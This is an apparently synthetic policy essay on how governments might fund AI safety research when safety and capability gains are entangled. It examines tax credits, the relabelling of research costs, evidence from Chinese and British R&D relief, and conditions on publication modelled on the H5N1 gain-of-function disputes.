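# Policy instruments for steering AI research when safety and capability knowledge are entangled

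## Why AI safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart

AI safety research aims to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from AI systems. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. The same findings often advance both, and where they do, the two are entangled. This complicates policy for a government or charitable funder that wants safety to advance faster than capability. Even if capability research is taxed or restricted, funding safety research as a category also funds some capability progress, possibly a lot.

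Both definitions depend on what researchers intend, which does not determine the effects of their work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to existential risks from AI, divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people spot misuse or hidden behaviour. Alignment research tries to make systems less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety research addresses risks from the setting around AI systems, such as malicious use. The paper describes general capability as things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A project in any of the four safety areas could improve these too.

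In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it neither pays for nor earns from. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capability externality" for a gain in general capability that safety research brings as a side effect. Suppose a researcher wants a model to score higher on a safety test. One method raises the score without changing the model's general ability. Another can reach the same score by making the model better at nearly everything, including the safety test.

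They think greater capability has a mixed effect on total risk, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage or serve a malicious user better. They therefore advise researchers to measure every method's effect on both safety and general capability, and to report both results.

### Three forms of entanglement

Training on human feedback can improve safety and capability together. People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers of the sort they liked. Safety researchers value the method because it fits a model's behaviour to human wishes. But many of those wishes concern ordinary tasks, such as summarising a text, answering a question or writing code, and, as Hendrycks and Mazeika observe, "users prefer smarter models". A model that pleases its users more is therefore largely one that can do more. Hendrycks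 and Mazeika suggest training on something narrower, such as moral considerations and the goods that people value for their own sake, including friendship, which should improve capability less. That might work, but developers earn their money from the ordinary tasks and have little apparent reason to stop training on them.

Sometimes a safety finding leads to a capability gain only later, when someone else reuses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, split truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A safety team studying the causes of false statements might publish a training method that removes many of them. A rival developer with no interest in honesty could then use the part that raises accuracy to build a better product. If the safety team tried the method only on a small, harmless model, an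 auditor who tests that model will find little to object to, because the externality comes from the published finding.

Better models also make safety work easier. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also improves robustness and monitoring. They suggest that systems that plan over longer periods might similarly act more prudently and take fewer irreversible steps. A capability laboratory can therefore truthfully say that its ordinary work serves safety.

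Some researchers argue that they have to advance capabilities because they cannot study certain long-term safety problems on weak models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many safety problems can be studied now, that capability research is hardly neglected, and that safety researchers can let others build the stronger models and then use them. This seems like good advice for a researcher choosing a project, but it helps a funder less, because they accept that the stronger models will be useful for safety once they exist.

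### The economists' remedy for a dirty technology

Economics has a standard answer to a harmful technology, which Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out for climate change. In their model an economy makes its goods from two inputs that can replace each other, a clean one such as renewable power and a dirty one such as fossil fuel. Scientists choose which of the two to improve, and they go where they expect the higher profit. While fossil fuels lead, a better part for a fossil-fuel plant has a larger market than a better part for a solar panel, so research keeps improving the technology that is already ahead. The government has two levers against this. One is a carbon tax, which is a Pigouvian tax, a charge set equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others. The other is a subsidy for clean research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous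 (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review of the research that followed, give a formula for the scientists' choice that reduces to this:

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (1 + q) × (1 + t)^ε × R

Here q is the rate of the research subsidy and t is the rate of the carbon tax. The exponent ε, which is greater than 1, measures how readily buyers switch between the two inputs. R is the ratio that would hold without any policy, and it grows as clean technology gains on dirty technology. Scientists choose clean research when the product exceeds 1. If R is 0.5 and ε is 3, a 100 per cent subsidy raises the product to 1, and so does a carbon tax of about 26 per cent. Once clean technology has caught up enough for R to exceed 1, the government can withdraw its support and emissions will still fall, provided the two inputs are close enough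 substitutes. The best policy uses both the subsidy and the tax. A tax alone falls short because inventors earn nothing from later inventions that build on theirs, and in an economy that is moving to clean energy most of those later inventions will be clean.

All this assumes that there are two kinds of research and that an official can tell them apart, because the subsidy q must reach only the clean scientists. The model also assumes that a discovery in one sector does nothing for the other. If each clean discovery instead improved dirty machines by the same proportion, the subsidy would speed up both technologies and leave R unchanged, so the government would have to pay it forever. Real cases lie somewhere between, and Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe later models in which some knowledge crosses from one sector to the other. In one of them, this makes research subsidies less important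 relative to the carbon tax. This suggests that as AI safety and capability research become more entangled, the case for steering by research subsidy weakens and the case for charging directly for harm strengthens.

Economists have been able to sort car-industry inventions by their effect on emissions. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion and co-authors, divided patents from 80 countries into dirty ones, for combustion engines, and clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen engines. According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, a 1 per cent rise in fuel prices was associated with roughly 1 per cent more clean patents and half a per cent fewer dirty ones. "Grey" patents, for combustion engines that burn less fuel, rose by about 0.3 per cent and were harder to classify. Grey inventions reduce fuel use per mile, but they also make combustion cars cheaper to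 run, so in theory they can raise or lower total emissions.

Much AI safety research looks grey in this sense. Climate policy also has an advantage that AI policy lacks, because a carbon tax falls on fuel, which officials can measure without examining patents. No one can measure the danger of an AI system that way, though some proposals would tax computing power as a proxy.

### Three invented projects

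The three invented projects in the table illustrate what goes wrong with a subsidy. Each project costs a developer $6 million and raises a safety score by 4 points. Customers pay the developer $1 million for every point of capability and nothing for safety. The government offers $3 million to any project that improves safety.

| Project | Safety gain | Capability gain | Profit without subsidy | Profit with subsidy |
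|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs | 4 | 0 | −$6m | −$3m |
| Training on human feedback | 4 | 4 | −$2m | +$1m |
| More pretraining, presented as work on truthfulness | 4 | 12 | +$6m | +$9m |

The developer would have paid for the extra pretraining anyway, so the government gets nothing for the $3 million it spends on that project. Human-feedback training goes ahead because of the subsidy and adds as much capability as safety. The detector, which a funder worried about capability would pick, still loses money. Doubling the subsidy to $6 million lets the detector break even, but pretraining then earns $12 million. Because every project gets the same subsidy, their ranking by profit cannot change, and a developer with only enough researchers for one project will put them on pretraining at any level of subsidy.

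Paying in proportion to the safety gain would not help either, since the gain is 4 in each case. To reverse the order, the government would have to deduct more than $1 million for each point in the capability column. It would then need to measure both safety and capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to do, but with payments depending on the results. The two measurements are also hard to separate. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post on the study *Safetywashing* (2024) by Ren, Basart and colleagues, reports that about half of the study's safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability.

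### Work that is nearly one-sided

Two of the three projects may have been chosen because they are difficult cases, and a funder could partly avoid the problem by looking for more work like the detector. Anomaly detection, the technique behind such a detector, is the running example in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper. They plotted how well various image-recognition models detect anomalies against how accurately they classify ordinary photographs. More accurate models were generally better detectors, as entanglement would lead one to expect, but it was also possible to improve detection without substantially improving accuracy. The same research category therefore contains methods that improve safety almost exclusively and methods that also improve capability. An official who funds particular methods, using both measurements, can be more selective than one who funds "anomaly detection" as a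 whole.

A measure that visibly reduces capability makes the objection stronger. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and the following month published its weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the later stages of training expanded. The company traced the skill to security-related material in the training data and security tasks among the training exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

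Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal, using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version.

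This evidence is attractive to a funder because it compares the same model with and without the safety measure. Moonshot also removed hacking skills that customers might have paid for, so there is little reason to suspect that it would have made the change anyway for profit. The model remained useful for ordinary work. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

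However, the removal offset only about one sixth of the gain in hacking ability from further training. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks, by Constantin's account. Further training without the removal would have added about 57 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points. Most of the remaining gain presumably came with the general coding skill that Moonshot wanted to keep. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model on three practice networks for simulated attacks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports performance comparable to that of an Anthropic model from June of that year.

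Removing the training data made one model safer, but the hacking ability it lost also had good uses. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their software, and a model that is worse at finding flaws is presumably worse at that. The knowledge gained by removing the data is also entangled, because it gives a developer who wants a better hacking model a good idea of which data to add.

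Some projects advance safety without advancing capabilities, and a funder who can examine projects one at a time should want to fund them. But there is no broad category of research that a tax office or a grants committee could name in a rule and trust to advance safety alone.

### Where policy can act

A government that cannot sort research by kind can still act at several points between the first proposal and the eventual damage:

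- Research labels: it can pay subsidies or tax credits for work that developers report as safety research.
- Publication: it can attach conditions to a grant that settle which findings the researchers publish, and when.
- Compute: it can tax the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, study and run models, whatever the purpose of the work.
- Demonstrated results: it can hold back its money until a team has shown that a method works, and pay then through a prize or a promised purchase.
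- Release: it can forbid a developer to deploy a model until the developer has shown that the model meets a safety standard.
- Harm: it can make developers pay for the damage their systems do, and require them to insure against it.

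## Subsidies and tax credits for research labelled as safety

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its spending on an approved activity from its tax bill. Many countries already give one for research and development (R&D), and some American legal scholars and campaigners want one specifically for AI safety research. Companies would choose their own projects and report the costs, and the tax authority would check some claims afterwards. Officials would not have to judge projects in advance, but they would have to define safety research, and that definition would determine which spending earned the credit.

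### The case for paying by category

AI developers collect most of the rewards of more powerful systems, while the public bears much of the risk of a large accident, malicious use or loss of human control. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), call this a market failure, and estimate that labs spend tens or hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. They think the textbook response, taxing or regulating the risk, is largely politically unworkable in the United States, where politicians see AI as a race with China and object to rules that slow only American firms. A tax credit avoids this objection because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

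Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, groups the credit with other rewards, such as government purchasing and public honours. Arbel supports it on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write a good law requiring it, which would be true even if Congress were more willing to regulate. When US law began to require seat belts in new cars, Volvo had already been fitting the three-point belt to its own for nine years. AI has no equivalent device for a law to require. Subsidised research might find one, and courts could then treat the best practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. Arbel also observes that much of the relevant knowledge is inside the labs, where regulators in Washington can't see it.

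The best argument for subsidising safety research as a category, rather than project by project, is probably that a lab's safety staff know where its models fail and which unfinished projects deserve more engineers. A grants committee would know less and take longer to decide. A tax credit leaves the choice with the staff and helps them argue for funding within the lab.

According to the tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft of the proposal, it argues that if the government pays nothing until it can measure safety precisely, capability research will keep its lead in the meantime. The government should therefore start with broad kinds of spending that an auditor can verify, and refine them as the field matures.

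Seat belts are an awkward comparison because they don't make a car faster and any tax inspector can recognise one. Much AI safety research also improves AI capabilities and is hard for a tax inspector to identify.

### A research credit, a buyer's credit and recapture

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would give developers a tax credit for safety research. In the draft that Narotzki reviewed, the credit covered alignment research, tests of robustness against attack, methods for interpreting a model's decisions, and training staff in secure design. Including staff training makes the credit broad, since almost any engineer at a lab could attend a course.

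Buyers would also get a credit. Arbel suggests, for example, 10 per cent on each token (the unit of text by which developers usually charge) bought from a certified provider. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would then have a reason to seek certification, much as Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers redesigned products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. The credit would pay for certified safety rather than research, so its value depends on how reliable the certification is.

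Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also make a developer repay its earlier tax credits if its system caused a serious safety failure, and would spend the money on public safety work. Their draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also proposed escalating tax penalties for developers who broke safety standards.

Recapture makes at least some money depend on outcomes, whatever label the research carried. But a developer can lose no more than it collected. A lab that has received $12.5 million in credits would repay $12.5 million whether its accident cost the public $20 million or $20 billion. Recapture would also let a lab that had mislabelled its research keep all its credits if it had no accident.

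### Where a rich company's next dollar goes

The leading developers can already afford safety research, so their need for a subsidy is not obvious. Arbel replies that the subsidy is meant to change how they allocate resources. A credit makes the safety team cheaper when a research director decides which team gets the next engineers or cluster of chips.

Arbel's model is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. These companies were rich too, but they had neglected rare diseases because the market was small. Regulators approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the following decades. These approvals are weak evidence for what a credit could do alone, however, because the Act also gave the maker of an orphan drug seven years of exclusive sales for that disease once the drug had passed its trials and been approved.

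Orphan status is also much more clearly defined than safety research. The usual test is whether fewer than 200,000 people in the United States have the disease, and officials can count patients. Companies have stretched even this rule. Some have won orphan status for medicines that also sell to a mass market, such as the arthritis drug Humira, and critics accuse others of dividing common diseases into small subgroups. But a company that stretches the rule still has to test its drug on people with the rare condition, so those patients may benefit.

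Arbel cites OpenAI as evidence that AI labs have an allocation problem. In July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

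This supports Arbel's diagnosis, since OpenAI had the chips and gave them to other work. It is less clear whether a credit would have changed that decision. Suppose a block of chips costs $100 million a year to run and would bring in $130 million if product teams used it. A 25 per cent credit is worth $25 million, so the company would give the block to its safety team only if it valued the team's results at more than $105 million, down from $130 million without the credit. A company that promises 20 per cent and delivers 1 or 2 probably values most of the extra safety work well below even the lower threshold.

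The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. A tax authority would need a much better definition than OpenAI gave this one team, because the definition would have to cover a whole industry.

### The 25 per cent credit

In March 2025, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a more detailed proposal, the *AI Security Tax Incentive*, which would give developers a 25 per cent credit for qualifying research. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than it had the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models become more capable. The Treasury and the tax service would run the scheme with technical advice from other agencies, and it would expire after ten years.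 The group asked Republicans to put the credit into that year's budget reconciliation package (Axios, 2025).

The proposal lists eight areas of research. A capability team could claim something in most of them:

| Area | What it covers | What a developer might claim for work it wants anyway |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Fitting systems to human values | Training on human feedback, which also makes a product more useful |
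| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Making AI agents more reliable on long tasks |
| Bias and fairness | Finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes | Improving a model in languages where it performs badly |
| Human–AI collaboration | Better ways for people and AI to work together | Most product design for assistants and coding tools |
| Transparency | Interpreting and explaining models | Tools for finding out why a model fails, which also help to improve it |
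| AI security | Protection against attacks and unauthorised access | Ordinary cybersecurity, including the protection of trade secrets |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Features that business customers already demand |
| AI governance | Oversight and risk management | Existing compliance work, though little capability research |

Alignment, safety, fairness and human–AI collaboration all cover things that customers pay for. In *AI Security Tax Incentives* (Haykel), the group's own explainer, fairness even means ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits, which would cover almost any improvement for the people a model serves worst. Work on security, privacy and governance is less likely to speed up capability, but a competent company already spends money on it. The credit would perhaps do the most good for interpretability, because less of that work pays for itself.

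The publication rule would screen out some opportunistic claims. A team with a valuable training trick would rather keep it secret than publish it to recover a quarter of its cost. But developers could redact findings for security reasons, and a lab could describe a project's safety results while leaving out the parts its competitors would want. If the lab published an entangled finding in full, its competitors would also get the capability gain.

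The rule about last year's spending matters even more, because the cost of the scheme depends on how Congress words that rule. Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix that has $40 million of qualifying research and applies the 25 per cent rate to all of it, for a credit of $10 million. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, the government would be paying $10 million for $1 million of additional research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000. Haykel also suggests that Matrix might subtract the $10 million from its taxable income rather than its tax bill. At the US corporate rate of 21 per cent, that would be worth $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of Matrix's qualifying research spending instead of the advertised 25 per cent.

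If a 25 percent tax credit applies only to increases in safety spending, a lab could cut its safety budget from $100 million to $50 million, restore it the next year, and collect $12.5 million. Measuring the increase against average spending over several earlier years would make this less attractive.

### How Chinese firms relabelled their costs

Relabelling is hard to observe because companies that do it have good reason to hide it. The most careful measurement is in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which studies InnoCom, a Chinese programme that cuts a company's profit tax rate to 15 per cent if it spends a large enough share of its sales on R&D. Before 2008 the required share was 5 per cent, and the normal tax rate for domestic firms was 33 per cent. In 2008 the government lowered the normal rate to 25 per cent and set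 separate thresholds of 6 per cent for small firms, 4 per cent for medium firms and 3 per cent for large firms.

The lower rate applied to a company's whole profit, so a firm just below its threshold could gain a great deal by reporting slightly more research. Tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year show many firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which had low tax rates before the reform, did not cluster then, but they too clustered at 3 per cent once the reform ended their special treatment. Chen and colleagues estimate that, among firms near enough to the thresholds to respond, the programme raised reported R&D in 2011 by 10 per cent for small firms, 17 per cent for medium ones and 25 per cent for large ones.

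Some of that increase existed only on paper. Chinese accounts list R&D as one kind of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. Adding research should have left a company's other administrative costs about the same, but they dropped sharply at each threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures, and value-added tax records, which include invoices from suppliers, made it difficult to invent purchases. Companies had most likely relabelled existing costs as R&D.

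Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabelling. They estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported R&D on average, ranging from about 4 per cent at the 10th percentile of firms to 42 per cent at the 90th. Firms with few promising research projects relabelled more. The programme also increased real research, by 16.4 per cent at the median participating firm. Part of the drop in administrative costs might reflect better bookkeeping or a real transfer of staff into research, but the results changed little when they assumed this was true of a quarter of the drop.

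They also used the model to ask whether China should have chosen an ordinary credit, similar to the American one, worth 20 per cent of research above a company's usual level. If nobody relabels, the credit costs only 0.15 yuan in lost tax for each yuan of new research, against a cost ratio of about 2.5 for InnoCom. If firms relabel a share δ of what they report, the cost of the credit becomes:

0.15 × [1 + δ ÷ (1 − δ) × (total real research ÷ new real research)]

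The government pays for relabelled costs in proportion to a company's whole research budget, but the new research may be only a small part of that budget. With relabelling at 24 per cent, the cost rises to 4.13. Under the formula, that cost implies that new research was only about 1 per cent of the total. The credit and InnoCom cost the same when relabelling is just under 14 per cent.

The threshold works better than a general credit because it makes auditing easier. InnoCom firms have to apply and undergo a special audit, whereas a general credit spreads the same inspectors over every company that does research. The model predicts no relabelling under the credit if inspectors could watch its claimants as closely as they watch InnoCom firms.

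Few companies develop frontier models, so a tax authority administering an AI safety credit could afford to audit each of them closely. But the Chinese inspectors had to tell research from travel and office salaries, while auditors at an AI lab would have to tell safety research from capability research, often done by the same people on the same chips. The statistical test would also be likely to miss relabelled spending. If a lab moved $50 million out of a $5 billion capability budget that was growing by half, the budget would rise by $2.45 billion instead of $2.5 billion, a difference nobody would notice.

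A government could offer a lower tax rate to labs that devote at least, say, 10 per cent of their research spending to safety. A lab at 9 per cent would then have a strong reason to relabel other research as safety to reach the threshold. Haykel's version of the American credit already contains a similar threshold, set at last year's spending, and a developer can cross it with one extra dollar.

### Error and fraud in British research relief

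British experience suggests that a tax authority can badly underestimate false claims but can also reduce them. HMRC, the UK tax authority, first estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6 per cent of its R&D relief in 2020–21. After examining a random sample of claims, it raised the figure to 16.7 per cent, or £1.13 billion. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the rate was 24.4 per cent in the scheme for small and medium-sized firms. *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (haskelecon, 2026) reports that about half of all claims broke the rules in some way, though fewer than one in ten showed signs of fraud. According to HMRC, a common error is claiming for spending that was not part of qualifying research.

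The government then changed the rules and HMRC tightened its checks. BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims* puts error and fraud at 5.9 per cent in 2024–25, or £481 million out of £8.2 billion. The head of the National Audit Office still qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts because of this and similar problems in other payments. The relief cost £8.0 billion in 2025–26, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), and ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes error and fraud as likely to fall further.

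The British figures count claims that break the rules, so Arbel could reasonably cite them as proof that enforcement works. They leave out claims for real research that a company would have done anyway, because those claims break no rule. A lab that classifies its human-feedback training as alignment research would probably comply with the American proposal too. Good enforcement could therefore bring the error rate close to zero while the credit still paid for very little new research.

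### Renaming $50 million

Suppose a lab reported $50 million of safety research last year and also spent $50 million making its agents more reliable. This year it does the same work but files the reliability project under robustness, so its reported safety research doubles to $100 million. A 25 per cent credit on the increase pays the lab $12.5 million for no new research, and a 25 per cent credit on the whole amount pays it $25 million.

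A competitor that starts $50 million of new safety research gets the same $12.5 million credit on its increase and pays the remaining $37.5 million itself. The lab that renamed its existing work is therefore better off by $50 million, the full cost of the research. Doubling the credit to 50 per cent leaves this difference unchanged, because the competitor then pays $25 million and the lab that renamed its work gains $25 million. A more generous credit reduces the cost of new research and increases the profit from renaming by the same amount.

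Crediting only the increase in safety spending makes relabelling harder to repeat, because the lab's baseline for the next year is $100 million and it has to find other research to relabel. A lab with a research budget of several billion dollars might still have enough to relabel every year until the scheme expires.

Penalties help only if the tax authority can show that a claim is false. If a lab caught relabelling other work as safety research must repay the credit plus a fine of 20 per cent of it, relabelling is still profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 83 per cent. The chance might be that high for an obviously false claim, such as one for footballers' wages, but it is close to zero for a reliability project that fits the legal definition of robustness research.

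### Arbel's replies

Arbel accepts that the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research is the most serious objection to the credit. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have designed audits and attestations to deal with it. Audits could catch invented projects and careless claims by confirming that the researchers exist, that they worked on the project and that the lab spent the money. It is much harder for an auditor to establish what the lab would have done without the credit. The reliability project does improve safety, so an engineer could also honestly attest to that.

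Arbel also argues that labs have little motive to cheat. They already have every incentive to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into more capability work would be irrational, especially with their reputations at stake. This argument has some merit. If a lab already funds every capability project it considers worthwhile, another $12.5 million will not speed it up much, and relabelling will mostly waste public money, which is less worrying than accelerating the capability race.

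But a lab can gain from relabelling its research as safety without diverting any money, because the label lowers its tax bill for work already under way. A company can want that even if it doesn't want to do more capability research. The reply also fits poorly with Arbel's argument about the next dollar. If capability teams at OpenAI had already had all the chips they could use, the safety team would not have had to beg for them.

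Reputation is a weak check too. The public learned about the chips because the team's leader resigned and complained, and because several people spoke anonymously to Kahn, some of them afraid of losing their jobs or their shares. They could cite a number that the company had promised and not delivered, but critics of a dubious research label would have no such number. After the resignations, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman wrote of the need for "harmony of safety and capabilities". This is a reasonable way to build AI systems, and it also gives the company an answer to anyone who accuses it of labelling capability research as safety. According to Tech Brew, Altman has since told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a description broad enough that a company could use it to claim tax credits for a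 wide range of research.

Arbel hopes that public honours would fill some of the gap, because a lab cannot fake the technical achievement needed to top a safety leaderboard. But a lab might top one just by building a more capable model, since such models do better on many safety tests. Arbel also cites a US workplace-safety scheme whose members display a special flag and have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. Safer workplaces are presumably more likely to qualify, so the flag may explain little of the difference.

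The remaining argument for a credit is that it is cheap and better than nothing. For a credit on increases alone, this argument is more persuasive than the renaming example suggests. If labs renamed a quarter of the increase they claimed, roughly the Chinese average for reported research, the government would pay about 33 cents for each dollar of additional safety research. Even if they renamed three quarters, it would pay a dollar, the same as a grant covering the whole cost.

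The calculation assumes that the credit caused the rest of the increase. AI research budgets are growing fast, and a lab that doubled all its spending would double its safety spending without giving safety a higher priority. It would still collect a quarter of the increase. Rewarding labs for raising safety's share of research spending would deal with ordinary growth, but it would also make renaming more attractive, because renaming a capability project as safety also reduces reported capability spending.

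A better credit would pay only for specific methods that improve safety with little effect on capability, such as some kinds of anomaly detection, and would require labs to register projects before starting them. Few labs would claim it, so the government could afford to audit them. But the government would have to list the eligible methods and revise the list as researchers found new uses for those methods. It would then be judging research method by method, which a credit was meant to avoid.

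## Research grants with conditions on publication

A funder that awards grants can attach conditions on what happens to the results, whereas a tax credit pays for a kind of research regardless of what it finds. The funder can pay for a project that might advance both safety and capability, read the results before the researchers publish them, and then decide who should see which parts. Because it tries to control where the knowledge goes, it doesn't need to identify research that advances only safety.

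Conditions on publication could matter a good deal for AI, because much of the harm from an entangled finding would come from other developers who read about it and apply it to much bigger models. A funder can step in before that happens without a new law, since researchers agree to its terms when they accept the grant.

### Ways to restrict a finding

A funded team might discover how to train a model to admit when it is unsure, and find that the same method lets the model learn from a third less data, which any developer would want to know about.

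The mildest condition requires the team to send its draft to the funder a few weeks before submitting it to a journal or posting it online. This does not itself restrict publication, but every stronger measure depends on it. The draft may also reach the funder too late, after the findings have already been shared. NSABB, the board that advises the US government on biosecurity, noted in its guidance on risky biology that researchers communicate findings at many points well before they write a manuscript, including in funding applications and seminars.

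The funder could approve the paper but delay publication for six months so that developers can adopt the uncertainty training first. This resembles a practice in software security, where someone who finds a flaw often gives the maker 90 days to fix it before telling the public. But a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once users install the fix, whereas the data-saving method will be as useful to a rival after six months as before. The delay would also gain only four months if another lab is four months from the same discovery.

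With redaction, the team withholds the training recipe but publishes its evidence that the model admits uncertainty. This works if the safety result and the capability result come from separate parts of the project. If one recipe produces both, other safety researchers can't check or build on the safety result without it. Competitors also learn that such a recipe exists, which is often a large part of the secret.

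The funder could instead send the full paper to a vetted group, such as government institutes and developers with good security. Adding recipients increases both the use of the safety method and the chance of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 3 per cent chance of leaking the paper in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 14 per cent with five recipients and 46 per cent with twenty. Restricting access this way may keep a method from criminals or careless developers, but it is less suited to preventing a race between the leading labs, because the group will probably include the companies best able to exploit the capability gain.

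Under secrecy by default, researchers publish nothing until someone approves it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, adopted this rule for most of its new research in 2018. The rule means reviewers don't have to spot every dangerous finding before publication. But researchers lose outside criticism, and academics lose the publications their careers depend on.

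### The bird flu papers

Biologists have had a similar dispute over H5N1 bird flu, which has killed roughly half the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The findings were entangled because the mutations that health officials should watch for in wild birds are also the ones an attacker would want to copy.

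Fouchier described the work at a conference in Malta that September, before NSABB had reviewed it. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers would get them privately. But no system for doing that existed, and in February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set one up fast enough, partly because of conflicting national laws.

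At the end of March the board read revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. Logistical failure only partly explains the reversal, because the board had also learned more about the risks and benefits. Still, a funder that wants vetted sharing has to agree the list of recipients, the secure channel and the legal basis before the first worrying manuscript arrives.

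### From redacting papers to banning experiments

In March 2012, while the board was reconsidering, the US government told its agencies to look for such research in the projects they funded. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. If an agency couldn't reduce the risk in other ways, it could ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily, classify the work or stop paying for it.

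A broader policy followed in May 2024. It combined the rules on dual-use research, meaning research that others could directly misuse, with those on pathogens made more likely to cause a pandemic, and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before they had to comply, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. The order defines this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or to spread (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff had understood the 2024 policy, wrote that the government had quickly rescinded it.

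The replacement policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, took more than 14 months. It bans federal funding for any experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. If such an outcome is possible but the risk is not substantial, an independent body must review the project before an agency funds it. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal falls outside it. Violators can lose their current grants and their eligibility for new ones for up to five years.

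After 2012 the government gradually moved its attention from papers to experiments, and publication is now a minor part of the system. A plan for reducing risk can include warning journals before submission, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health-preparedness agency, states that the policy is not meant to impede researchers from publishing basic or applied work.

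An AI funder can only partly follow the approach used for dangerous virus research. A virus can escape from the laboratory that made it, so stopping the experiment prevents an accident as well as a publication. Training a small model usually carries no comparable danger, and the funder needs the experiment's safety result.

The new policy, which replaced lists of organisms with a judgement about risk, also shows how hard it is to write such a rule without a list. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support. Under NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous stayed on hold until it had issued guidance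 and the review body existed. AI reviewers would start in a worse position, because there has never been a comparable list of dangerous algorithms.

### Open or classified

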